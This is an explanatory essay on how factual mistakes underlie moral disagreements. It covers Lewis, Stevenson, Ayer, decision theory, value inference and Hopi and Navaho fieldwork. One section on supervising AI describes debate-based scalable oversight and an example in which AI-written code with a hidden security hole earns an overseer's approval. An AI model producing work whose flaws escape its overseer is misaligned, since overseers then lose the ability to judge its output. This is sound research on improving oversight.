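# Factual Mistakes Behind Moral Disagreements and Apparent Errors of Value

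## What does it mean for a moral disagreement to rest on a factual mistake?

A moral disagreement is about what is right or wrong, what is good or bad, or what someone ought to do. People who disagree morally often also disagree about facts, such as whether the death penalty deters murderers or whether fish feel pain. So some moral disputes may come from false beliefs that evidence could correct, and some judgments that look cruel may come from an honest mistake. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have tried to find out how much moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes.

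### Lewis's witches

C. S. Lewis gave an example in *Mere Christianity*. He thought that all peoples recognize much the same moral law, and a man had objected that three hundred years earlier the English were putting witches to death. Lewis answered that people have stopped executing witches because they have stopped believing in them. If people did believe that some of their neighbors had sold themselves to the devil and were using the powers they got in return to kill people, drive them mad or bring bad weather, he wrote, then surely everyone would agree that these neighbors deserved to die. Lewis saw the end of the executions as an advance in knowledge but not a moral advance, just as a man is not humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks the house has no mice.

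This is a claim about why people do not execute witches now. It is not a history of how the trials ended, since courts could have stopped convicting for other reasons while most people went on believing. As an argument, the case for hanging a particular woman has three parts:

- Value premise: anyone who uses devilish powers to kill her neighbors deserves death.
- Factual premise: this woman uses devilish powers to kill her neighbors.
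- Verdict: this woman deserves death.

The factual premise of a moral argument concerns a non-moral fact, which is a fact about what is, was or will be the case that a person can state without calling anything right, wrong, good or bad. The value premise concerns what matters, how much it matters, or what ought to be done if the factual premise is true.

Lewis's point is that the verdict loses its support without the factual premise. It also loses its support if the factual premise stays and the value premise goes. Someone who thinks the state may never kill a prisoner will reject the verdict even if the woman really is a witch. Either change defeats only this particular argument for hanging her. It doesn't prove that she deserves to live, since she might have poisoned a neighbor, and a judge could condemn her for that.

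Lewis assumed a little too quickly that we share the value premise that witches would deserve death. Opponents of capital punishment reject it. A court also needs a value premise about how much proof to require before it kills someone, and a firm believer in witches could still think it monstrous to hang a woman on a neighbor's word. A seventeenth-century judge and a modern reader therefore probably differ over both facts and values. Still, the judge's verdict is a good candidate for what can be called an apparent value error, a judgment that looks like the product of bad values, whatever its real cause.

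### Stevenson and Ayer on what people argue about

In *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963) distinguished two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. In a disagreement in attitude, two people have attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, because one is for something and the other is against it, or less for it, and again neither will let the matter rest. For example, two men planning to dine together may want different restaurants. People can also disagree in belief about attitudes, as when they differ over whether voters will favor a new tax.

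Stevenson's main example was a wage dispute in which a union says the workers should be paid more and the company says they should not. The two sides may hold different beliefs about how far the cost of living has risen, or about what the company could pay and still make a profit. They also want opposite things, and Stevenson argued that this clash of attitudes determines which facts are relevant and when the argument is over. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss the point, even if it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's present attitude. Once the company comes to favor the higher wage, the two sides will stop arguing about the cost of living, even if they still disagree about it. If they agreed on every fact and the company still refused, neither would think the dispute settled.

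An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* shows how alike disagreements about facts and disagreements about values can look from outside. Two medical researchers are arguing about whether to develop a treatment. In one version, both want to cure the disease but disagree about whether the treatment would work. In the other, they agree that each of two treatments may cure a different disease, but there is money for only one, and they disagree about which disease to target. A clinical trial could end the first argument but not the second.

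Stevenson thought that science could settle moral disputes only to the extent that shared beliefs would in fact cause people to share attitudes, which is a psychological question. He thought it possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no error of logic, and still disagree because of temperament, early training or social position, though he declined to say how likely that was. He considered the opposite assumption, that agreement on the facts will always bring agreement in attitude, a useful working rule because it leads people to look for discrepancies in their beliefs, but he thought it had no proper foundation as a prediction.

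A. J. Ayer had already taken a more extreme position in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that telling a man he acted wrongly in stealing money states only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. On this theory, moral sentences are neither true nor false, so two people who utter opposing ones do not contradict each other. G. E. Moore objected to theories of this kind that if one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they are obviously disputing about value. Ayer replied that people never really dispute about value.

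Ayer's evidence was what people say when they argue. They tell their opponent that he has mistaken someone's motive, misjudged the effects of an action, or overlooked the special circumstances. Or they try to show that the action belongs to a type he already condemns. All of these are questions of fact. Ayer thought this method usually works because the people we argue with have mostly had the same moral education as we have. When someone with a different moral education accepts all the facts and still disagrees, we give up arguing and resort to insults.

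Ayer denied that people can argue about values, not that their values differ. If he is right, people will argue about facts even when they disagree because of their values, so the content of a moral argument is poor evidence of what caused the disagreement.

Ayer also challenged doubters to invent an argument about value that is not really about logic or fact. People sometimes make an opponent doubt a principle by finding a case where it gives a result he cannot accept. Ayer could call that a matter of logic, since it depends on consistency, but it can change what someone values. So people who agree on the facts but still disagree about value can do more than abuse each other.

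Both men thought that moral words chiefly express or influence attitudes, and many philosophers reject that. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, and they treat a moral disagreement as a conflict of belief about those truths. Whichever side is right, factual premises can still be separated from value premises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, both camps can agree that conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts often cause moral disagreements.

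### Three definitions

A derivative disagreement is a moral disagreement that exists only because the parties hold different beliefs about non-moral facts. Suppose two people both want whatever policy on murder saves the most innocent lives. One supports the death penalty because she thinks it deters murder, and the other opposes it because he thinks it does not. If she would still support executions after learning that they deter nobody, their different beliefs about deterrence are not the only source of the disagreement, so it is not derivative, even if they often cite crime figures when they argue.

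A disagreement under shared facts is a moral disagreement that remains when the parties accept the same relevant non-moral facts. It is fundamental if it would also remain if the parties reasoned clearly, were impartial and reflected carefully.

Moral judgments can go wrong even when people agree on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Psychology* lists impartiality, awareness of the non-moral facts and freedom from failures of rationality as separate conditions, and a disagreement can fail any one of them while meeting the others. In Stevenson's wage dispute, for example, both sides could see the company's books and agree on every figure, yet still disagree about what is right because each wants the money. This disagreement under shared facts would not be fundamental if it vanished once both sides judged the matter as outsiders with nothing to gain. So every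 fundamental disagreement is a disagreement under shared facts, but many disagreements under shared facts may not be fundamental.

Other writers use different terms, and their meanings don't match exactly. *Moral Disagreement* calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope to reach, which is close to "fundamental" as defined here. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* calls a disagreement "deep" if it comes from moral judgments that don't rest on more basic ones, such as judgments about the moral status of the fetus. A disagreement could be deep without being radical. Two people might have no further principle to appeal to about the fetus, but one of them might still change her mind after another year of thought.

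The weaker property is also far easier to study. A researcher can describe the same case to everyone and see whether they still disagree, but can't make the participants impartial or give them years to reflect. Philosophers also disagree about which influences count as defects. Many treat emotion as a distortion, while others think it sometimes helps people to see what matters. For this reason, *Moral Disagreement* calls any confident estimate of the amount of radical disagreement premature. That includes hopeful estimates such as the convergence conjecture, the claim that most moral disagreement would disappear if everyone were fully informed, rational and impartial.

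### Differences that look like factual mistakes

People can reach opposite moral judgments because they live in different circumstances. Some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it. If each society is judging only what is right under its own conditions, their judgments are compatible and might both follow from a more basic principle that everyone accepts. *Moral Disagreement* notes that the philosopher John Mackie saw this possibility but played it down. Lewis relied on a similar idea when he wrote that men have differed over whether to have one wife or four, but have always agreed that a man may not simply have any woman he likes.

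Infanticide under scarcity has the same structure. A mother in a band of foragers may be unable to feed two infants through the winter, and trying to keep both alive would probably kill both. She and a mother in a rich city might share the principle that a parent should save as many of her children as she can, even though it leads the forager to kill one infant and the city mother to raise both. Neither has a false belief for evidence to correct. One way to find out whether they disagree is to ask each about the other's situation. If the city mother hears about the winter and says she would have done the same, they never disagreed morally. If she says it was still wrong, they do disagree, and knowing the facts has not resolved it.

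People can also disagree because they weigh shared values differently. In Stevenson's example, a boy named John wants to play football and his mother does not want him to, though they agree about the dangers. Very likely both care about his safety and his enjoyment but differ over how much of one is worth giving up for the other. That difference belongs in the value premise, which covers how much things matter as well as whether they do. In practice it can be hard to tell from a factual difference. John and his mother would have sounded much the same if she had instead believed that injuries were ten times as common as he thought.

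Stevenson observed that ethical terms are ambiguous and that opponents may use the same one in different senses, so some disputes are partly verbal. A word that sounds factual but contains a moral judgment is more troublesome. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, takes "person" as an example. People usually apply the word in line with the moral views they already have, so a disagreement about who is a person often restates an underlying moral disagreement. In the abortion debate, this can be mistaken for a biological question, because both sides agree that killing a person is seriously wrong and seem to need only to settle whether a fetus is one.

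Smyth argues that "human" has often worked in the same way, and quotes Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot who addressed the Jews directly and doubted whether a Jew could really be human. Peter expected the Jews to understand him, so he can hardly have thought that they lacked human minds. His complaint was that they denied the Son of God. The one non-moral belief behind his judgment, that Jews do not accept Jesus as divine, was true. His error was in the value he put on the people who held that view, and teaching him anatomy would not have corrected it.

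### Why this matters for supervising AI

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. A person marks the better of two answers from a model, or approves or rejects a piece of work, and training then pushes the model toward what was approved. An overseer is the person, or the trusted model standing in for a person, whose judgments are used to train or approve an AI system. The system can pick up an overseer's mistakes, including mistakes about the world that look like mistakes about morals. For example, a witch-hunting magistrate serving as overseer would mark down every answer that recommended freeing the accused, because he believed in witchcraft.

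Overseers also face AI work that is too long or too technical for them to judge reliably alone. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help them judge it. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the better supported one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge. Because the judge in a consultancy hears no opponent, the comparison gives some idea of what the opponent contributes.

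Suppose such a method checks facts perfectly but can check nothing else. The magistrate learns that there are no witches. His value premise stays the same, but his verdicts change, and so does the model trained on them. Now suppose the overseer is Peter the Venerable. The method finds no false belief behind his contempt for the Jews, and the contempt goes into the training data. Facts alone don't determine what ought to be done, so the method can correct an overseer's judgments only where the errors are factual. Where the values are bad, better facts can even make a verdict worse. A magistrate who would gladly hang any heretic will free one he wrongly believes is orthodox, but will hang him if someone corrects the mistake.

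## How can false beliefs be told apart from different values?

Suppose two officials at a drug agency, Adler and Brandt, are deciding whether to approve the same drug. Each multiplies the chance that the drug will cause serious harm, *p*, by the weight they give that harm, *H*, and refuses the drug if the product exceeds the drug's benefit, which is 1. Adler believes the chance of harm is 0.3 and gives the harm a weight of 5. Brandt believes the chance is 0.05 and gives the harm a weight of 30. The product is 1.5 in both cases, so both officials refuse the drug.

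If the true chance is 0.05, Adler has made a factual mistake. Once she learns the truth, her product falls to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and she approves the drug. Brandt already believed the chance was 0.05, so he still refuses. Their original votes don't show whose refusal came from a false belief and whose came from different values.

Watching them vote on more drugs may not help. Suppose Adler always overestimates the chance of harm by a factor of six, and Brandt always gets it right. For a drug whose true chance of harm is *q*, Adler's product is 6*q* × 5 and Brandt's is *q* × 30, so both equal 30*q*. If every drug has a benefit of 1, both officials will always refuse drugs with a true chance of harm above one in thirty and approve the safer ones.

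### State-dependent utility

Decision theorists know a more general form of this problem. In their standard theory, a person gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. She picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all states of probability times utility. Utility is state-dependent if the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. For instance, $100 is worth more to a man if his house has just burned down.

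Let *p*(*s*) be the person's probability for state *s*, and *u*(*s*, *x*) the utility to her of outcome *x* in that state. Now take any other probabilities *q*(*s*), as long as both sets are above zero in every state, and define new utilities:

*v*(*s*, *x*) = [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] × *u*(*s*, *x*)

In every state, *q* times *v* equals *p* times *u*. So a person with beliefs *q* and utilities *v* gives every act the same expected utility as the original person, and makes all the same choices. The same trade-off holds for Adler and Brandt, since his probability of harm is a sixth of hers and his weight on harm is six times as large.

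Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption may be reasonable, but a person's choices can't confirm it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that even when constant utilities fit the choices, other combinations of beliefs and utilities fit them equally well, so the choices don't identify the person's beliefs.

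Bets can be used to measure people's beliefs, but they can mislead when the outcome also changes how much someone needs the money. Suppose Brandt has approved a drug that he thinks has a 5 percent chance of proving harmful. A researcher offers him either a ticket that pays $100 if the drug proves harmful or a ticket that pays $100 if a spinner lands on red, and adjusts the spinner until he doesn't care which he gets. If a dollar were worth the same to him whether or not the drug proved harmful, that would happen when red comes up 5 percent of the time. But if Brandt would lose his job over a harmful drug, he would need the money more in that case. If a dollar would then be worth about eight times as much to him, he won't be indifferent until red comes up about 30 percent of the time, and he will look as pessimistic as Adler.

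In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) derived a person's beliefs and utilities together from her actual preferences and those she would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. They required the two sets of preferences to be consistent. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that their method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and does not guarantee a unique answer about what she believes. An alternative method that Karni and Schmeidler had designed does guarantee a unique answer.

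*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes that alternative. It uses one ranking of acts and another of lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as "the drug is harmful and Brandt has $100." The two rankings must agree within each state. No researcher can hand Brandt a lottery that decides whether a drug is harmful, so he has to imagine such lotteries and say which he would prefer. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs*, the proposed solutions in general need data "well beyond choices over acts."

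### Values and errors

These theories assume that people choose consistently, which they often don't. AI researchers face this harder case in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what someone values from how they behave. They represent the values as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed even for a person who chooses perfectly, because many reward functions can produce the same behavior.

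Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result about people who make mistakes. They modeled a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of her errors, including those that come from false beliefs. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. The proof is one line long, because a planner can produce the same behavior whatever the reward function is. More observation can't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

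Brandt's refusals are therefore compatible with his wanting to protect patients and being good at it. They are also compatible with his caring about nothing and refusing out of habit. He might even want to hurt as many patients as possible and always pick the action that serves this aim worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first description, even if it seems more sensible than the others. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate each description. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little extra code, so the malicious Brandt is about as simple as the protective one. The Brandt with no aims is among the simplest descriptions of all. A realistic account of a human being, with all the biases psychologists have measured, is probably much longer, though Armstrong and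 Mindermann argued for this only informally. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen description is short.

In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents," Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that anyone who infers values from behavior needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about what their neighbors want, so they must already share some of them.

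The theorem puts no limit on how perverse a planner may be, so it is less alarming than it sounds. An observer who assumes that officials usually try to get what they value, and are fairly good at it, can rule out the malicious Brandt. But that assumption doesn't distinguish Adler from the real Brandt, since both pursue what they value and do the arithmetic correctly. To tell them apart, the observer has to know or assume something about what each of them believes.

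### Inferring values from misinformed people

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to build such assumptions into a program. They simulated people walking around a small grid of streets to find lunch. The program compares many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they prefer immediate rewards, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed path and combines that with how plausible the walker was to begin with.

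In one example, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe when a shorter one would have led past a donut store. A noodle shop nearby is closed. He may have been avoiding the donuts, or he may have set out for noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. His path suggests that he likes noodles a lot if he firmly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he knew it was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability.

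Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path in their own words, and another 31 to explain a path that ended at the farther of two donut stores. For both paths, the three most common explanations were the three that the program rated highest, and they included false beliefs. In a separate test, a walker ate at a donut store twice and at the cafe once. The program put the probability that he preferred the cafe at 59 percent, treating the donuts as a temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 percent agreed, which is so close to an even split that it gives the program little support.

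All of these tests measured success by agreement with human judges. If people commonly misjudge why others act as they do, a program that agrees with them is wrong too, and Evans and colleagues named finding another standard as a priority. The lunch example is also unusually easy, because a walker who is wrong about the noodle shop discovers his mistake at the door, and an observer can watch him change course. A magistrate who is wrong about witches may hang people all his life without discovering his mistake, so an observer may never see him change course.

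Later work has dealt with other kinds of ignorance. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains odd behavior as the result of imperfect memory, but assumes that both the modeled person and the program know how the world works. That could fit an official who forgets a trial result, but not a magistrate whose theory of illness is wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied someone who chooses badly at first and improves in one of two specified ways. They proved that some methods can learn this person's preferences and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. But a person whose false belief is never tested against evidence may not improve as this learner does.

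The observer can also lack information that the person acting had. A doctor may withhold a drug because she has seen a rash that nobody wrote down. Anyone who reads only the records may think she misjudged the drug or cares too little about the patient. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, the doctor may have acted on information missing from the records.

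### Modeling what an overseer believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) applied the idea to people who judge AI systems. An overseer may approve bad work because she doesn't mind its faults or because she hasn't noticed them. Lang and Forré proposed modeling her beliefs about the AI's behavior to interpret her feedback.

The model starts with a set of features, which are the properties of the AI's behavior that matter to the overseer. An "ontology" lists the features each piece of behavior really has, and the overseer's "feature beliefs" are the features she thinks it has. Her values give each feature a number. The true worth of the behavior by her own values is the sum of the numbers for its real features, while her feedback reflects the sum for the features she believes it has.

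One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns code with a security hole that the overseer fails to detect. Suppose she gives 5 points for code that works and takes off 8 for a security hole:

| Program | What it is really like | What she believes | Her score | Worth by her own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, no hole | Works, no hole | 5 | 5 |
| B | Works, obvious hole | Works, has a hole | −3 | −3 |
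| C | Works, hidden hole | Works, no hole | 5 | −3 |

A developer who trains the AI on the rater's uncorrected scores will teach it to write programs like C as readily as programs like A. Knowing what the rater believed about each program lets the developer correct the scores. Her score for program A shows that she gives 5 points for working code, and her score for program B shows that she takes off 8 for a hole. Program C works but has a hole she didn't know about, so it is worth −3 to her, although she gave it a 5.

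This works only because she noticed the hole in B. If she never noticed any holes, she would score all three programs at 5, and her scores would fit any opinion about holes. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty "ambiguity" and describe when it disappears. Her values can be written as a list of numbers *w*. Her feedback is then *Ew*, where the table *E* holds the features she believes each behavior has, and the true worth is *Λw*, where *Λ* holds the real features. A change *d* in her values does not affect her feedback if *Ed* = 0, and does not affect what anything is really worth to her if *Λd* = 0. The belief model is "complete" if *Λd* = 0 whenever *Ed* = 0. Her feedback then determines the true worth of everything the AI does.

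The guarantee holds only if the developer knows which features each output really has, including faults the overseer missed, and what the overseer believed about each output. The value the overseer places on an output must also be the sum of the values she places on its features, and her feedback must follow from her values and beliefs with no other source of error, such as fatigue or a wish to please her employer.

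Nobody will have an exact model of the overseer's beliefs, so Lang and Forré relaxed that requirement. A substitute model is good enough if it is complete and "covers" the correct one. It covers the correct model if, for any values the overseer could have in that model, some values in the substitute produce the same feedback and the same true worth. They suggested building covering models from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and whose internal representations might supply the features. Adding features makes it easier to cover the correct model, but it also gives the overseer's values more ways to vary without affecting her feedback. Lang and Forré offer a theory and a research plan, and they have not shown that the approach works with real overseers.

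A wrong model of a person's beliefs can also create new errors. Suppose a developer assumes that Brandt, like Adler, believes the chance of harm is 0.3. To explain his refusal, the developer gives him a weight of 5 instead of 30. An AI system trained on that estimate will approve the drug on his behalf to correct a factual mistake he did not make, even though he would still refuse if he knew all the facts.

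### Four practical tests

Behavior alone doesn't reveal what people believe, so researchers need another way to find out. The easiest is to ask what the person would think if the facts were different. Adler would say she would approve the drug if the chance of harm were only 0.05. Brandt, who already thinks it is 0.05, would approve it only if the chance were lower still. This is close to what Schmeidler and colleagues added to the theory.

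Such an answer is a prediction about oneself, and people may predict badly. They may also want to seem open to evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. Some suppositions are also hard to take seriously. For example, a magistrate who has spent his life hunting witches may not know what he would think if witches didn't exist.

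Instead of predicting how a person's verdict would change, researchers can correct the belief and see what happens. This works only if someone knows the truth and the person accepts it. If data from a new clinical trial lower Adler's estimate only from 0.3 to 0.22, her product is 1.1, and she still refuses. She then looks like Brandt, even though a slightly lower estimate would have changed her vote. So researchers have to measure both the belief and the verdict after the correction. A changed verdict can also mislead, because the new information may have changed another of Adler's beliefs, such as how honest she thinks the manufacturer is, or she may have learned from it what answer the researcher wanted.

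A third test is to stipulate the facts. The researcher describes a drug with a 0.05 chance of serious harm, asks everyone to judge it, and sees who still disagrees. This works even if nobody knows the true chance for any real drug. But people don't always believe the description. If Adler distrusts drug companies and reads "0.05" as "probably 0.25," her product is 1.25 and she refuses, and the researcher wrongly concludes that she disagrees despite accepting the same facts as everyone else. Descriptions also leave things out, and people fill the gaps with their own beliefs, for example about how many patients will take the drug.

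All three tests can also miss a belief that the researcher didn't think to ask about. Brandt's weight of 30 might rest on a belief that the harm is permanent, even though it looks like a pure value. If the harm usually passes within a week, he too has made a factual mistake, and telling him the right probability won't reveal it. An in-depth interview might, because the interviewer can keep asking why the harm matters so much to him.

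Interviews are slow, though, so researchers can do few of them, and the interviewer has to interpret what people say. Language models can speed up part of this work. *TruthSplit* (2026) uses them to sort disagreements into value conflicts, differences of definition, gaps in assumptions and differences of priority. But its category of assumption gaps includes both empirical and normative assumptions, so a difference like the one between Adler and Brandt could be put there whether it was empirical or normative. Faster sorting also doesn't help if people give reasons that had no influence on their judgment. Brandt may cite permanent harm to an interviewer because it is the best argument he can think of, and go on refusing the drug after he learns that the harm isn't permanent.

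## What did philosophers find when they studied Hopi and Navaho ethics in the field?

In the mid-twentieth century, two American philosophers tried to separate beliefs from values by living with or interviewing people whose morals seemed different from their own. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. John Ladd studied the Navaho and published *The Structure of a Moral Code* in 1957. Few philosophers followed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), nearly half a century passed before empirical work by philosophers became prominent.

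### What the earlier surveys left out

Readers already had plenty of evidence that moral customs differ. In 1906 the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck began publishing an enormous survey of the world's moral ideas, and the American sociologist William Graham Sumner published *Folkways*. But books like these mostly described which acts various peoples praised and condemned, with little about what those peoples believed about the acts. Doris and Stich (2005), in *As a Matter of Fact*, explain that Brandt saw this gap as the main obstacle, because without the beliefs nobody could tell how much of the moral diversity came from different ideas about, for example, religion or the cosmos.

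In his encyclopedia entry *Ethical Relativism* (1967), Brandt imagined one group that approves of killing their parents at a certain age and another that is horrified by the practice. The first group may think the killing is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. Both groups might then agree that children should treat their parents in whatever way the parents' long-run welfare requires, and disagree only about what happens after death. An ethnographer who recorded the custom but not the belief about the afterlife would make a moral disagreement that derives from a factual one look like a clash of values.

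Brandt thought that to show a moral disagreement doesn't come from different factual beliefs, a researcher has to find two people or groups who attribute the same properties to an act and still judge it differently. He called any such disagreement "fundamental," even if impartiality or more thought might remove it.

The German psychologist Karl Duncker had argued in 1939 that such cases would be hard to find. He thought that people judge an act by what it means in their situation, and that the same outward act often means different things. One of his examples was lending at interest. When most borrowers were poor people trying to survive a misfortune, a lender who charged interest was profiting from their need, but if the borrowers are merchants who use the money to earn more, the interest is a share of their gains. People who condemned the first and accept the second may not have changed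 their values. Duncker expected that two peoples who gave an act the same meaning would generally value it the same way.

This is a testable prediction only if "meaning" is limited to non-moral facts, such as who borrows and why. If the meaning of an act includes whether it counts as exploitation, people who judge it differently will automatically give it different meanings, and no fieldwork could prove Duncker wrong. The word "cruelty" raises the same problem. Brandt reported in 1967 that social scientists had come to believe that people everywhere disapprove of cruelty, but two peoples who both condemn it may disagree completely about which acts are cruel.

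### The captured birds

Brandt lived among the Hopi as an observer and questioned Hopi informants about general matters as well as particular acts. Some remarked on how hard his questions were, and they were amazed at the suggestion that ethical questions might have no right answer.

In Brandt's best-known case, Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as pets, tying them to a string and taking them out to play. The play was rough and the birds seldom lived long. One informant told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt thought many white Americans would object, and he wanted to know why the Hopi didn't.

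The objection depends on a value premise, that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for amusement, and a factual premise, that the play makes the bird suffer. The Hopi might have accepted the first and rejected the second. Brandt therefore tried to find out whether they believed that animals feel no pain, and found that they held no such belief. They also did not believe that animals were rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering, which would have made the birds' case resemble that of the parents. Doris and Stich report that Brandt made a concerted effort to find a plausible factual explanation and found none.

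Brandt's findings made a factual explanation less likely. The Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. All else equal, that belief should make someone more troubled by a bird's suffering. Brandt concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude," though he warned that the uncertainties of ethnography made it hard to be confident.

Different circumstances don't explain the case well either. The forager killed one infant to save another, but the birds died in a game.

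Brandt argued by elimination, so his conclusion depends on whether he considered every plausible explanation. The Hopi might have believed that birds feel pain, but only faintly. They might have thought that rough play taught children something they would need as hunters. A belief in kinship with animals could also have come with other beliefs, such as beliefs about what animals owe people. An interviewer who asks only whether animals feel pain will miss all three possibilities, though none of them is a reason to think Brandt was wrong. To rule out the first, the interviewer would need to ask how much a bird suffers compared with a dog or a child.

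### Qualified attitudes

Brandt was interested in the Hopi partly because he had a theory of how people can justify moral judgments. In his theory, a person starts with judgments about particular cases and with general principles, then tests them against what Brandt called her "qualified attitudes." These are the attitudes she would have if she were impartial, vividly aware of the relevant facts, and in a normal state of mind, free of conditions such as insanity, exhaustion or depression.

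In *Hopi Ethics* Brandt went further and suggested the theory might explain what moral words mean. He proposed that a speaker who says an act would be wrong means roughly that she would feel obligated not to do it if she were normal, impartial and fully informed. On that definition, a Hopi man and a white American could say opposite things about the birds and both be right, since each is talking about himself. Brandt later gave up the definition but kept the idea that qualified attitudes justify moral judgments.

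The theory gives one justified judgment for all if everyone's qualified attitudes toward the birds would agree, but Brandt's finding suggests that they would not. The Hopi adults seemed to accept the relevant facts. They gained little from a child's game, so self-interest probably doesn't explain their attitude, and there is no reason to think they were all exhausted or deranged. If the same holds for the white Americans who object, the theory justifies the Hopi in accepting the play and the Americans in condemning it. Brandt accepted that his theory led to this kind of relativism, and later philosophers used his finding against moral realism.

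Doris and Stich point out a stranger result of a stricter theory, on which an act is wrong only if everyone in ideal conditions would judge it wrong, and right only if everyone would judge it right. If the Hopi and the Americans would still disagree in those conditions, the children's play is neither right nor wrong.

But the theory requires vivid awareness, and an interview about beliefs is poor evidence of that. A man can know that birds feel pain the way many meat eaters know what happens in a slaughterhouse, giving the right answer when asked but otherwise not thinking about it. He might come to object if he spent an afternoon closely watching a bird die. The Americans, for their part, may picture more suffering than the bird feels if they grew up on stories about talking animals. Brandt's interviews are therefore better evidence that the two sides shared beliefs than that both attitudes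 were qualified.

In *Ethical Relativism* Brandt stated the relativist conclusion more cautiously. He imagined some people who see equal welfare as a basic human right and others who are indifferent to it, although both groups have the same beliefs about what equality is and what it would bring. If both sides were already impartial and more information probably wouldn't change their views, he wrote, one might cautiously accept that this method can't resolve every ethical dispute. He added that such a case would need much more analysis, and a check that the two views were not simply typical of the rich and the poor.

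### Ladd's Navaho study

Ladd relied mainly on one respected elder, whom he questioned through interpreters about what people should do and why. He treated the answers as parts of a moral code and tried to work out which basic principles, combined with the elder's beliefs about the world, would produce the particular rules.

Many of the rules were familiar, such as those against stealing and killing and those in favor of helping others. The reasons were less familiar to someone raised to think that theft is wrong in itself. The elder defended the rules largely by saying that a person who broke them would get into trouble, or that others would not help him when he needed it. Ladd interpreted the code as egoistic, meaning that it was ultimately justified by a person's own welfare. The code still required people to look after one another, because each person's welfare depended on everyone else's.

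Here people accept similar rules but may have different value premises. A man who avoids theft because it leads to trouble and a man who thinks it wrong in itself will agree about nearly every theft, but they will disagree about one that is certain to bring the thief no trouble. Adler and her colleague at the drug agency also voted the same way for different reasons. A survey of customs can therefore miss real differences in value, as well as suggest differences that don't exist.

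Ladd's interpretation is open to doubt because people who aren't egoists also appeal to self-interest when they teach morality. Parents in Boston, for example, tell their children that thieves get caught. The elder may have given the reasons he thought would persuade anyone, including a visiting philosopher. One man's account also can't show how widely other Navaho shared his reasons.

Brandt asked how a researcher could establish whether a Navaho agrees that something is morally wrong. The researcher may first need to find a Navaho expression that means the same as "morally wrong." Or perhaps it is enough to show disagreement if the man would feel no guilt about the act, or if his preferences conflict with the researcher's. These tests can give different results, because someone may feel guilty about an act he thinks permissible, or dislike an act without thinking it wrong. Brandt complained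 that anthropologists had not discussed such questions enough.

### Did the Hopi and their critics judge the same act?

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams turned Duncker's argument against Brandt. She argued that acts, words and institutions take their meaning from their culture, so an outsider can't be sure that two peoples who seem to disagree are judging the same thing.

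Brandt had conceded part of this in his 1967 entry, where he asked whether theft is the same thing in societies with different systems of property, and whether incest is the same thing where people count kinship differently and disagree about its effects. A researcher can try to remove these differences by describing an act abstractly, but informants are less likely to understand more abstract questions, and their answers are less reliable.

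In *Morality and Cultural Differences* (1999), John Cook blamed much moral relativism on the "projection error," his term for the mistake of interpreting an action in another culture as if it had happened at home. A white American who sees a Hopi child dragging a bird on a string may think of a boy at home who has often heard that this is cruel and enjoys the bird's distress. The Hopi child may only be playing, with no thought of hurting anything. The children's motives would then differ, and motives are non-moral facts. If the American objects only to delight in suffering, and the Hopi would object to that too, the disagreement is derivative.

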